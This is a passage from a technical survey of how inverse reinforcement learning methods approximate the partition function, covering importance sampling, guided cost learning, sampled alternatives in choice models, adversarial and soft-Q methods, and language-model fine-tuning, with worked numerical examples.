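After a fifth of the trajectory, the Laplace method gave the true goal a higher probability on average, but its wrong predictions were so confident that its Brier score was no better than that of an even guess. By the halfway point, it was the more accurate method. This makes sense if the person has usually committed to a route by then, because the remaining choices are mostly variations on one path. However, the method also ignored noise in the observed positions, which may explain some of its early overconfidence.

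One remedy is to expand around each good route separately and add the results. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) does this for predicted trajectories, using Laplace's method with one Gaussian for each of several distinct modes. It approximates a learned probability distribution rather than one derived from a reward, but the same sum would recover the missing half of Z in the obstacle example. However, the learner has to find the routes first, and their number can double with each added obstacle. Ten obstacles in a row, each with two good sides, give 1,024 routes.

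*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) replaces the expansion with a set of worse trajectories, from which it builds Z, and adjusts how much each one contributes. The set can include routes on both sides of an obstacle.

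## Approximating the sum from sampled trajectories

The learner draws N trajectories τ₁, …, τ_N from a proposal distribution q and uses them to estimate the partition function Z. These samples can cover both sides of an obstacle without the learner having to find each good route first. A robot can also generate them by trying out motions, so it doesn't need to know in advance where each action leads.

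### Importance sampling

Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by q(τ) turns the sum into an average over trajectories from q:

Z = Σ exp(β r(τ)) = Σ q(τ) × [exp(β r(τ)) / q(τ)]

The learner replaces this average with the average over its sample:

Z ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(β r(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ)

Dividing by q corrects for the proposal producing some trajectories more often than others. If q can produce every trajectory in the choice set, the estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off.

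Suppose a choice set has 1,000 trajectories, ten with reward 5 and the rest with reward 0. With β = 1, Z = 10e⁵ + 990 ≈ 2,474. The ten high-reward trajectories contribute 60% of this total, but 50 uniform draws miss all ten about 60% of the time.

| Good trajectories in 50 uniform draws | Probability | Estimate of Z | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 3,948 | 1.8 |
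| 2 | 7.6% | 6,897 | 2.7 |

The estimates average 2,474 over many samples, but no single estimate is close to that. The effective sample size in the last column, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is roughly the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be as informative. It is low when a few trajectories carry most of the weight. But it reaches its maximum of 50 when the sample contains no good trajectories, because the weights are then all equal. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't guarantee that the sample includes the good trajectories.

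A better proposal would give half its probability to the ten good trajectories. The estimate from 50 draws would then have a standard error of only 70, about 3% of Z. But the learner can build this proposal only if it knows roughly which trajectories are good, and that depends on the reward it is trying to infer.

The same weights give an estimate of the gradient:

∇ log P(c | θ) ≈ β [Φ(c) − Σ wᵢ Φ(τᵢ) / Σ wᵢ]

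This estimate is called self-normalised because it divides by the sum of the weights, so any constant factor in q cancels.

A poor sample can make the inferred reward grow without limit. Suppose a learner is estimating θ, the reward of the ten good trajectories, from data in which people choose one of them 60% of the time. If its sample contains no good trajectory, the model's expected share of good choices is zero for every θ, so the gradient is always positive and θ keeps rising. If the sample contains one good trajectory, θ settles at 4.3, and if it contains two, at 3.6, compared with a true value of 5.

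### Sampling from a fixed policy

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample with a fixed policy π, such as one that picks actions at random. The importance weight includes the baseline policy U that distinguishes relative entropy IRL from maximum entropy IRL:

w(τ) = exp(θ · Φ(τ)) × U(τ) / π(τ)

where U(τ) and π(τ) are the probabilities of the trajectory's actions under each policy. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the model and the proposal, so they cancel, and the learner only has to run π and record what happens. Changing π affects only the accuracy of the estimate, but changing U changes the model itself.

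On a 50×50 grid where moves sometimes failed, ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories were enough to learn a reward similar to the true one. Maximum entropy IRL, which had to estimate a model of the environment first, did not learn the reward for reaching the goal. Boularias and colleagues also tested their method on ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, using ten recorded human attempts and 290 features. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the method learned a reward that let a simulated player catch the ball every time, although the search for the player's policy started from other human recordings.

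A fixed policy fails when it almost never produces good behaviour. In the earlier 50-step task, a random policy produces any given action sequence about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

### Sampling near the demonstrations

Adding noise to the demonstrations is one way to sample competent trajectories. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) do this in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*. Their method, path integral IRL, assumes only that small changes would not improve a demonstration. They used it to learn how a robot should position its arm and plan grasping motions, and it outperformed earlier methods on problems with many dimensions.

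Like the Laplace approximation around a demonstration, this method can miss a good route on the other side of an obstacle. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* found that path integral IRL did not learn to avoid obstacles in simulations of a moving point. The paper attributes this partly to two features with opposing effects, one of which pulled the point back towards its start.

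Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, note that Kalakrishnan and colleagues also suggested dropping the importance weights, which means leaving out the division by q. The average of exp(β r(τᵢ)) then approaches

Σ q(τ) exp(β r(τ))

This is the partition function of a different model, in which each trajectory counts in proportion to how often the proposal q produces it. Trajectories that q never produces are excluded from the choice set. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of this new sum, not of the original Z.

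For a fixed q, the effect on the inferred reward is the same as adding log q(τ) / β to every trajectory's reward. For example, suppose people reach for a target and miss it by a distance x with mean 0 and variance 1. If the reward is −½θx² and β = 1, the true θ is 1. A learner that compares these reaches with unweighted samples of variance 2 infers θ = 1 − ½ = 0.5. It underestimates how much people care about accuracy because its samples are already concentrated near the target. If the samples have the same variance as the demonstrations, it infers θ = 0.

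Finn and colleagues found a similar error in a simulation with 40 demonstrations from known distributions. Without the weights, their learned behaviour had roughly the right average but varied far too much. Their method trains the proposal to favour high-reward trajectories, so the unweighted sum counts the reward roughly twice, once in the sampling and once in the exponential. To compensate, the learned reward comes out too weak.

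### Guided cost learning

If q(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z, every importance weight equals Z, and one draw gives the exact answer. The learner cannot construct this proposal directly without knowing Z, but it can train a policy to approximate it. Guided cost learning, the method of Finn and colleagues, retrains the policy as the reward changes:

1. Start with a random policy or one fitted to the demonstrations.
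2. Run the policy to collect a few trajectories and add them to those from earlier rounds.
3. Update the reward with the weighted gradient.
4. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward, with a bonus for randomness and a limit on how much it can change, and return to step 2.

The samples come from several policies, so each trajectory's weight uses its average probability density under all of them. Finn and colleagues found that with small batches, the reward often grew without limit unless they added the demonstrations to the samples. Adding them prevents the problem in the earlier example, where the sample contained no good trajectories. The true density of the demonstrations is unknown, so they approximated it with a single Gaussian.

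The weights still matter after this step. Suppose the learner in that example has 50 poor samples and adds five demonstrations, three good and two poor. If it gives all 55 trajectories the same sampling probability, its estimate of θ is 3.3 instead of 5, because good trajectories are far more common in the sample than in the choice set.

Finn and colleagues tested their method on a PR2 robot with 20 to 30 human demonstrations per task. They compared it with relative entropy IRL, which used a fixed controller fitted to the demonstrations. Both methods represented the reward with a neural network.

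| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The dish figures are success rates, where success meant putting the dish in the correct slot without breaking it. The almond figures are the average share of almonds that landed in the cup. Relative entropy IRL had at least as many samples in both tasks, so the number of samples does not explain the difference. In simulations, giving the earlier methods more samples generally didn't help, because the samples all came from the same distribution.

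The drop from 84.7% to 34% shows a weakness in the learned reward. Finn and colleagues found that, for complex motions, the reward explained the demonstrations only locally and was hard to use in new situations. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know what the demonstrator valued.

Retraining can also make the proposal too narrow. If the policy takes one of two equally good routes only once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 50 trajectories has a 95% chance of missing that route, and missing it halves the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues use Gaussian policies, each centred on a single path, so each is poorly suited to covering both routes.

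### Planning the comparison trajectories

A learner can plan the trajectories it uses for comparison instead of sampling them at random. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) start with a fixed sample and repeatedly add the trajectory that is best under the current reward.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) builds the whole set this way and can discard all but the latest trajectory. It gives each planned trajectory τᵢ a weight that depends on how its reward compares with that of the demonstration c:

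γᵢ = exp(r(τᵢ) − r(c))

This weight is the usual Boltzmann factor under the current reward, with no correction for how the planner chose the trajectory. The method therefore compares the demonstration with a small, changing set of trajectories and does not estimate Z for the full choice set.

The paper acknowledges that a trajectory outside this set could have a higher reward than the demonstration. To reduce this risk, its method accepts a change to the reward only if the new best trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in total reward. In simulations with one, four and five obstacles, learning took six, two and two rounds respectively. But the demonstrations came from the same type of planner that generated the alternatives, so these results don't show how the method handles human mistakes.

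*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) changes the calculation so that the learner can update the reward and the sampling policy after each observation. Log Z is an obstacle to this because it doesn't split into separate terms for each observation, so the method replaces the negative log-likelihood with an upper bound that compares the average reward of the demonstrations with that of the samples. The method outperformed several established IRL algorithms on simulated benchmarks.

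Because this bound uses ordinary averages, it depends more on a good sampling policy. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, the Boltzmann model gives good trajectories a total probability of 60% at θ = 5. Importance weights can recover this figure from a large uniform sample, but an ordinary average of that sample gives 1%.

### Sampling alternatives without estimating Z

Economists often have thousands of observed choices, which lets them estimate preferences from a small sample of the alternatives. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) showed how to do this when listing every available home is impractical.

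Suppose a person chooses i from the full set C, and the researcher then draws a smaller set D that contains i. Let π(D | i) be the probability of drawing D after that choice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that i was the chosen option, given D, is

P(i | D) = exp(β r(i)) π(D | i) / Σ exp(β r(j)) π(D | j), summed over the options j in D.

The full partition function appears in every term and cancels. This works because, under IIA, the odds between two options in D don't depend on the rest of C. The method also requires that the researcher could have drawn D if the person had chosen any other option in it. If D is equally likely whichever of its options the person chose, the π terms cancel too, leaving an ordinary Boltzmann model over D.

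For example, suppose people choose from the 1,000 trajectories, and the researcher pairs each choice with one other trajectory at random. Among pairs with one good and one poor trajectory, people will have chosen the good one about 148 times as often as the poor one. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, which is the true reward. One alternative per choice is enough to recover the reward if there are many choices. But only about one pair in 250 contains a poor choice and a good alternative, so this design would not work with 20 robot demonstrations.

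In *Sampling of alternatives for route choice modeling*, Frejinger, Bierlaire and Ben-Akiva (2009) apply McFadden's correction to routes. They assume that travellers choose among all paths because leaving some out could bias the estimates, though they call this assumption "behaviorally questionable".

An earlier version, *Sampling of Alternatives for Route Choice Modeling* (Frejinger and Bierlaire, 2007), describes the sampling method in detail. A random walk starts at the origin and favours roads on or near the shortest route to the destination. The probability of generating route j, written q(j), is the product of the probabilities of the turns along it. The researcher draws several routes, includes the one the traveller took, and adds log(kⱼ / q(j)) to the reward of each route j, where kⱼ is the number of times route j appears in the resulting set.

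Frejinger and Bierlaire tested this on a network with 170 routes and 3,000 simulated choices, drawing ten routes for each choice. They fixed the weight on length at −0.3, multiplied all the weights by a separate scale, and included a path-size term to correct for overlapping routes.

| Estimate | True value | Corrected, path size from all routes | Corrected, path size from sampled routes | Uncorrected, path size from all routes |
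|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 | 0.994 | 0.724 | 0.141 |
| Weight on path size | 1 | 1.04 | 0.411 | −1.02 |
| Weight on speed bumps | −0.1 | −0.087 | −0.226 | −2.82 |

Without the correction, travellers appear willing to go 9.4 units further to avoid a speed bump, when the true figure is 0.33. The sampled routes are mostly short, so the uncorrected model underestimates how much travellers care about length.

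The correction alone isn't enough if the researcher calculates path size from the sample, because a route may overlap with many routes outside the sample. Nobody can list all the routes on a real network to measure this overlap, so Frejinger and colleagues propose an expanded path size, which uses the sampling probabilities to approximate it.

McFadden's result also depends on the Boltzmann model being correct. Guevara and Ben-Akiva warn that large choice sets can easily violate the model's assumptions, for example because nearby homes have similar unobserved qualities, and they extend the method to other models. McFadden's paper discusses evidence of such a violation in Washington, D.C. The estimates imply that doubling the number of homes in a neighbourhood increases its weight in the choice by only about 41%, other things being equal, whereas the weight would double if every home counted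 as a separate option.

### Short lists of candidates in driving models

Driving researchers often replace Z with a sum over a short list of plausible manoeuvres. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) assumes that drivers think of several possible trajectories, predict their outcomes and make a Boltzmann choice among them. On this assumption, the list represents what the driver considered, so the sum needs no importance weights. But the paper also describes the list as an approximation to the full partition function, in which case the sum would need importance weights.

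The list of candidate trajectories combines 11 target speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, with up to three lanes, the current one and those next to it. A smooth polynomial curve connects the car's current state to each target over five seconds, giving about 30 candidates. In a simulation of how other cars would respond, each one follows its recorded path unless the manoeuvre brings the driver's car too close, in which case it brakes. The reward has features for speed, comfort, distance to other cars, collisions and the braking that the manoeuvre forces on others.

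Huang and colleagues tested the model on 100 vehicles from recordings of US Highway 101. For each segment, they took the three most probable candidates and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's actual position.

| Model | Average error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-change rules | 4.50 m |
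| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The comparison favours the models with learned rewards because they made three guesses, while the other two models made one. The advantage of separate rewards may also be overstated. Each car was visible for only about 50 to 70 seconds, but Huang and colleagues divided its path into 50 five-second segments, so neighbouring segments must overlap heavily. They assigned the segments at random to training and testing, so the training data included parts of most test segments.

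The design of the list also affects the inferred reward. When both neighbouring lanes are available, two-thirds of the candidates are lane changes, so with all weights at zero the model gives a lane change a probability of two-thirds. Most drivers stay in their lane, and the reward weights have to account for the difference. The fitted weights may therefore overstate how much drivers dislike sideways acceleration. The sum also includes only generated candidates, not the driver's own trajectory, so the "probability" of a demonstration can exceed one.

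Errors in the simulated outcomes can also distort Z. When the other cars could not react, the average test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 m with separate rewards and from 2.68 to 3.17 m with a shared one, even though the models fitted the training data slightly better. Huang and colleagues suggest that some realistic manoeuvres appeared to lead to a crash and so contributed too little to Z. They also acknowledge that their list may not cover every manoeuvre.

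Driving models can use importance weights too. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) uses a version of guided cost learning in which a search algorithm estimates Q-values and samples actions from a softmax over them. Multiplying the action probabilities gives q for the whole trajectory, and dividing by q corrects for the label bias that step-by-step sampling would otherwise introduce. The learned rewards performed about as well as a manually tuned reward, or better. However, the demonstrations came from the same planner, so the study does not test whether the method can recover human drivers' preferences.

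## Replacing the sum with a trained policy or classifier

Guided cost learning trains a policy to produce useful samples, then weights those samples to estimate Z. A learner can also estimate log Z without these weights, either from the policy's average reward and entropy or by training a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's trajectories, with log Z as one of the classifier's parameters. Other methods learn soft Q-values and sum only over the actions in each state.

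### A lower bound from a trained policy

For any distribution q over the trajectories in the choice set,

log Z = log Σ q(τ) [exp(β r(τ)) / q(τ)] ≥ Σ q(τ) [β r(τ) − log q(τ)] = E_q[β r(τ)] + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the Boltzmann distribution, so they are equal only when q(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z.

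In a deterministic environment, q(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities, so the learner can estimate the lower bound on log Z by running the policy. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus maximises this bound, so training the policy brings it closer to log Z.

The table applies the bound to the earlier choice set of 1,000 trajectories, where ten have reward 5, the rest have reward 0, and β = 1.

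| Policy | Average reward | Entropy | Bound on log Z | Implied Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same good trajectory | 5 | 0 | 5 | 148 |
| All 1,000 equally often | 0.05 | 6.91 | 6.96 | 1,051 |
| The ten good ones equally often | 5 | 2.30 | 7.30 | 1,484 |
| Boltzmann distribution | 3.00 | 4.81 | 7.81 | 2,474 |

With any other policy, the estimate of Z is too low, so the demonstrations look more probable under the current reward than they are. Suppose 60% of demonstrations are good, θ is the reward of a good trajectory, and the policy stays uniform throughout training. The estimated log-likelihood per demonstration is then 0.6θ − 0.01θ − log 1,000, which rises with θ without limit. Between θ = 5 and θ = 10, the estimate rises by 2.95 while the true log-likelihood falls by 1.49. Above θ ≈ 11.7, the estimated probability of a typical demonstration exceeds one.

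The learner has to keep retraining the policy as the reward changes. In principle the choice set contains every trajectory, but a good trajectory that the policy hasn't discovered has almost no effect on the estimate.

When outcomes depend on chance, even a perfect policy may leave a gap. In the earlier gamble, the path approximation gives log Z ≈ 7.7, and most of Z comes from winning. But a policy can choose only whether to gamble, so its average reward plus the entropy of its choices is at most log(e + e²) ≈ 2.3. The policy that reaches this maximum gambles 27% of the time, as in the maximum causal entropy model. Training a policy this way therefore avoids giving winning too much weight, as the path approximation does.

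### Learning Z with a classifier

A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which produces samples, against a classifier, which tries to distinguish those samples from real data. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) shows that one version of this method is equivalent to guided cost learning, with the demonstrations as the real data and the policy as the generator.

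If demonstrations have density p and the policy's trajectories have density q, the best classifier gives a trajectory the probability p(τ) / [p(τ) + q(τ)] of being a demonstration. The learner already knows q, so Finn and colleagues build it into the classifier and use the Boltzmann model for p. With β = 1, this gives

D(τ) = [exp(r(τ)) / Z] / [exp(r(τ)) / Z + q(τ)]

The log odds that τ is a demonstration are then r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Training the classifier fits the reward function r and a single number for log Z.

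In the example with 1,000 trajectories and a uniform policy, each good trajectory is 60 times as common among the demonstrations as among the policy's samples, so its log odds are 4.09. Each poor trajectory has log odds of −0.91, and the difference of 5 is the true reward of a good trajectory. With the reward of poor trajectories fixed at 0, log Z must be 6.91 + 0.91 ≈ 7.8, which is also correct. Unlike the lower bound, the classifier can recover Z even with a bad policy, if it has enough samples. But if a small sample contains no good trajectories, the classifier's fit can keep improving as θ rises without limit, just as in importance sampling.

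Finn and colleagues prove that the best value of Z is its importance-sampling estimate from an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. At that value, the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the reward parameters equals the gradient of the maximum entropy IRL objective. They also prove that the policy's loss is log Z − E_q[r(τ)] − H(q), which is the gap between log Z and its lower bound.

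If a reward model is flexible enough to shift every reward by a constant, shifting log Z by the same constant leaves the classifier unchanged. The learned Z therefore has no meaning on its own unless something fixes the reward's zero point.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method, leaves q out of the classifier. Once its policy matches the demonstrations, the best classifier outputs one half for every input, so it no longer contains a reward.

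### From trajectories to single steps

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the trajectory classifier and found that it learned poorly. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant", it scored 461, compared with 1,538 for the expert. A classifier over whole trajectories has only one example per demonstration and overfits easily. Their method, adversarial IRL, classifies single steps instead:

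D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each now provide 50,000 examples. On the ant, this version scored 1,239, close to GAIL's 1,359.

The change also alters what the classifier learns. When the policy matches the expert, f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which is the soft Q-value minus the soft value of the state. The values of exp(f) then sum to one over the actions in each state, so no separate partition function is needed. The explicit choice set is now the actions available in one state, and f accounts for what follows each one. The match with the likelihood gradient is also more fragile, because it holds only when the policy is already optimal for the current f.

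This f reproduces the expert's behaviour, but it can fail as a reward when the environment changes. In the earlier four-junction network, f is −1.11 for the road of length 1 from junction 1 to junction 2, and −0.42 for the direct road of length 2 to the destination. If engineers redirect the shorter road straight to the destination, it becomes the better choice, but a planner that uses the old f as its reward still takes the longer road.

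Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a correction h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They prove that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and chains of links join all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

To test this, they disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs after learning the reward, then trained a new policy. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl and scored 130. Training on the true reward gave a score of 316, and GAIL's original policy scored −59. But the restriction can lower the score when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted one, probably because the true reward there doesn't depend on the state alone.

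### Noise-contrastive estimation

The classifier doesn't need a trained policy. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, compares the data with samples from a fixed distribution q. *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) describes the method as replacing −log Z with an extra parameter c and estimating it together with θ. With equal numbers of demonstrations and noise samples, the log odds are

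β r(τ) + c − log q(τ)

Maximising the ordinary likelihood over c would fail, because raising c makes every demonstration look more probable. Training the classifier limits c, because raising it too far also makes the classifier misclassify noise as demonstrations.

Training a classifier is more stable than importance sampling because the weights in its gradient are bounded. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) shows that they are always below one. If the model makes a trajectory 6,000 times as likely as q does, that trajectory has an importance weight of 6,000, but its weight in the classifier's gradient is 6,000/6,001.

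Every option in the choice set must be one that q can produce. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) states that the noise must cover the whole domain. The noise should also resemble the data. If it consists of random arm movements, almost any reward that favours smooth motion separates them from human demonstrations, so the classifier learns little about what the person wanted.

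A single c is also not enough if the choice set varies, because each starting point or destination has its own Z. One solution is to train the model to pick out one real trajectory mixed with several noise samples. All the options have the same c, so it cancels. With each reward corrected by −log q, this is McFadden's method for sampled alternatives. Another solution is to predict log Z from the context. In *Joint Learning of Energy-based Models and their Partition Function*, Sander, Roulet and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to do this alongside the reward-like score, for choices among sets or permutations.

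A learned parameter can also bound log Z from above. For any number b,

log Z ≤ b + Z e^(−b) − 1

with equality when b = log Z. Since Z appears here without a logarithm, an average over importance samples estimates the right-hand side without bias. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-Normalising the Likelihood* uses an extra parameter in this way to obtain a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Its error therefore runs in the opposite direction to a trained policy's: the demonstrations look too improbable, not too probable. Estimating the bound still requires samples that cover the important trajectories.

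### Inverse soft Q-learning

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid training a reward and a policy against each other by learning only soft Q-values. With β = 1, these determine the policy through a softmax, and the reward through the soft Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the soft Q-values in s.

The learner chooses Q to maximise

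E_demo[φ(Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first term is the average reward that Q implies for the demonstrated steps, with φ penalising large rewards. The second term includes the soft value of the starting state, which equals log Z in a deterministic environment without discounting. The objective therefore still compares the demonstrations with all the alternatives, but each sum has only as many terms as there are actions in a state. The objective is also concave in Q, so if Q can take any values, every local maximum is a global maximum.

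If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, one version of the objective becomes

minimise −E_demo[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E_demo[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²]

The first term is the negative log probability of the demonstrated actions. The second penalises the squared rewards, and a larger α weakens the penalty.

The penalty affects the inferred reward because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. In the four-junction network, anyone who drives from junction 2 to junction 3 must continue to junction 4. If one of those roads had length 0.5 and the other 2.5, drivers would behave as they do when both have length 1.5. Without discounting, the penalty is smallest when the two rewards are equal, so the learner splits the total length evenly between the roads, whatever their true lengths. This is harmless unless the network changes, for example if someone builds a new road out of junction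 3. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics.

For continuous actions, where V(s) is an integral, Garg and colleagues train a separate policy and replace V(s) with that policy's average Q-value plus its entropy. This replacement is the earlier lower bound applied to one state.

With a single demonstration of a simulated humanoid, their method scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On a hopping robot, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But this was measured in the environment where the learner was trained, so it doesn't show that the learned rewards would still match the true ones if the dynamics changed.

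### Next tokens and whole replies

Developers also commonly train language models on demonstrations, which are replies to prompts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the prompt and the tokens before it. The partition function at each step sums over only the vocabulary. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, a 100-token reply takes 100 sums of 50,000 terms, while a single sum over all 100-token replies would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the two approaches to paying the same debt in instalments or all at once.

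Next-token probabilities add up to one at every step, so the probabilities of whole replies also add up to one, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes. Normalizing at each step doesn't have to cause label bias. Adding a token is a deterministic action, so a next-token model can represent any Boltzmann distribution over replies if its scores are soft Q-values. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show that this correspondence is one-to-one in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. But the network has to predict the value of everything that could follow each token, and a real network may do this badly.

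### Discriminative fine-tuning

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, normalise over whole replies explicitly:

P(y | x) = exp(β s(x, y)) / Σ exp(β s(x, y′)), summed over all possible texts y′.

They worry that SFT raises the probability of good replies without directly lowering that of bad ones. For example, after training on "The bigger number between 9.11 and 9.9 is 9.9", the model may still have a high probability of ending the sentence with 9.11. Their main method, DFT, uses the model's log probability of the reply as the score s.

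The algorithm estimates the sum by sampling replies from the original model with an added instruction, such as "You are an unhelpful assistant", and dividing each term by the probability of sampling that reply. Each training step uses only two or four samples per prompt. Because the gradient divides by the estimated sum, noise in the estimate biases the gradient. The algorithm reduces this bias by keeping a moving average of the estimate for each prompt.

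Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 61,000 prompts and replies. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks. The last method also uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 61.79 |
| DFT | 62.84 |
| DFT without the moving average | 52.45 |
| SFT followed by DPO | 62.98 |

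The one-point gain over SFT probably comes from how the algorithm estimates the sum, rather than from normalising over whole replies. The best setting was β = 1, where exp(β s) is the model's probability of the reply. The exact sum over all replies is then one and its logarithm is zero, so the exact objective is identical to that of SFT.

The likely explanation is that the updates lower the probability of the sampled bad replies. The other experiments fit this explanation. Using four samples instead of two should give a better estimate of the sum, but the average fell to 62.47, and Guo and colleagues suspect overfitting. Sampling with a helpful instruction instead of an unhelpful one also lowered the average, to 62.35. In practice, the choice set seems to consist of the demonstrated reply and a few deliberately poor ones.

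DFT2, a version that needs less computation, averaged 62.56. It divides the log probability by the reply's length and drops the importance weights. It works only because its samples define a different choice set from the set of all possible texts. Guo and colleagues justify dropping the weights by noting that sampled replies have much higher scores than random text, but there is so much more random text that it dominates the sum over all texts. With β ≈ 3.3, the setting they used here, a reply with an average token probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.1 to the sum. Gibberish with an average of one in a million contributes about 10⁻²⁰, but there are 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The sum also grows without limit as longer texts are allowed.

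### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply inverse soft Q-learning to language models. They minimise the average over the demonstrated tokens of

−log π(a | s) + λ[log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

Here, s is the text so far and a is the next token. The term in square brackets is the implied reward for that token, and setting λ = 0 gives SFT. As in SFT, the only sums are over the vocabulary. Each update took 4% longer than an SFT update on the smallest model timed and 31% longer on the largest.

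On summarisation, translation and maths problems, the method improved performance slightly and produced more varied replies. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards tracked quality, using a version trained partly on the model's own replies. The rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard summarisation score, compared with −0.05 for SFT. On maths problems, the correlation was only 0.17.

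These correlations are hard to interpret because they cover replies to many prompts. Without discounting, and with no value after the final token, the rewards for a reply add up to log P(reply) + V(prompt), so total reward would rank replies to the same prompt exactly as probability does. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect which prompts are easy, not which replies are good.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) return to the feature-matching gradient in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, generates several replies from the current model, measures features of each whole reply with a neural network, and adjusts the model until these features match those of the demonstrations. They connect this to feature matching with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In its ideal form, that penalty weights each reply by its probability under the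 original model, as in relative entropy IRL, so fluent replies far outweigh gibberish in the choice set.

On coding and translation tasks, energy-based fine-tuning was more accurate than SFT and matched reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs an automatic check of each answer, such as running the code. It also predicted held-out demonstrations better than either method. Unlike SFT, it has to generate new replies throughout training, because the expected features change whenever the model does.

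## Partition functions in Bayesian reward inference

Training a policy or a classifier usually produces one reward function. A Bayesian learner keeps the whole posterior, which shows what the demonstrations leave uncertain. For a set D of N independent demonstrations c₁, …, c_N from the same choice set, the posterior is

P(θ | D) = P(θ) × exp(β Σ r_θ(cᵢ)) / [Z(θ)ᴺ × P(D)]

The posterior over reward parameters θ has two normalisers. Z(θ) sums over all the options the person could have chosen, and P(D) integrates over all possible values of θ. Samplers avoid computing P(D), but they still need Z(θ).

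The standard sampler is Metropolis–Hastings, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It proposes a reward θ′ near the current θ and moves there with probability min(1, a). If proposals are equally likely in both directions,

a = P(θ′ | D) / P(θ | D) = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] × exp(β Σ [r_θ′(cᵢ) − r_θ(cᵢ)]) × [Z(θ) / Z(θ′)]ᴺ

In the ratio of the two rewards' posterior probabilities, P(D) cancels because it is the same for both, but Z(θ) and Z(θ′) remain because they differ. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, call such a posterior doubly intractable because an exact answer would take infinitely many steps, each requiring an infeasible calculation. P(D) does matter when comparing whole models, such as two values of β. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) points out that this comparison requires both normalisers.

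### A normaliser that looks constant

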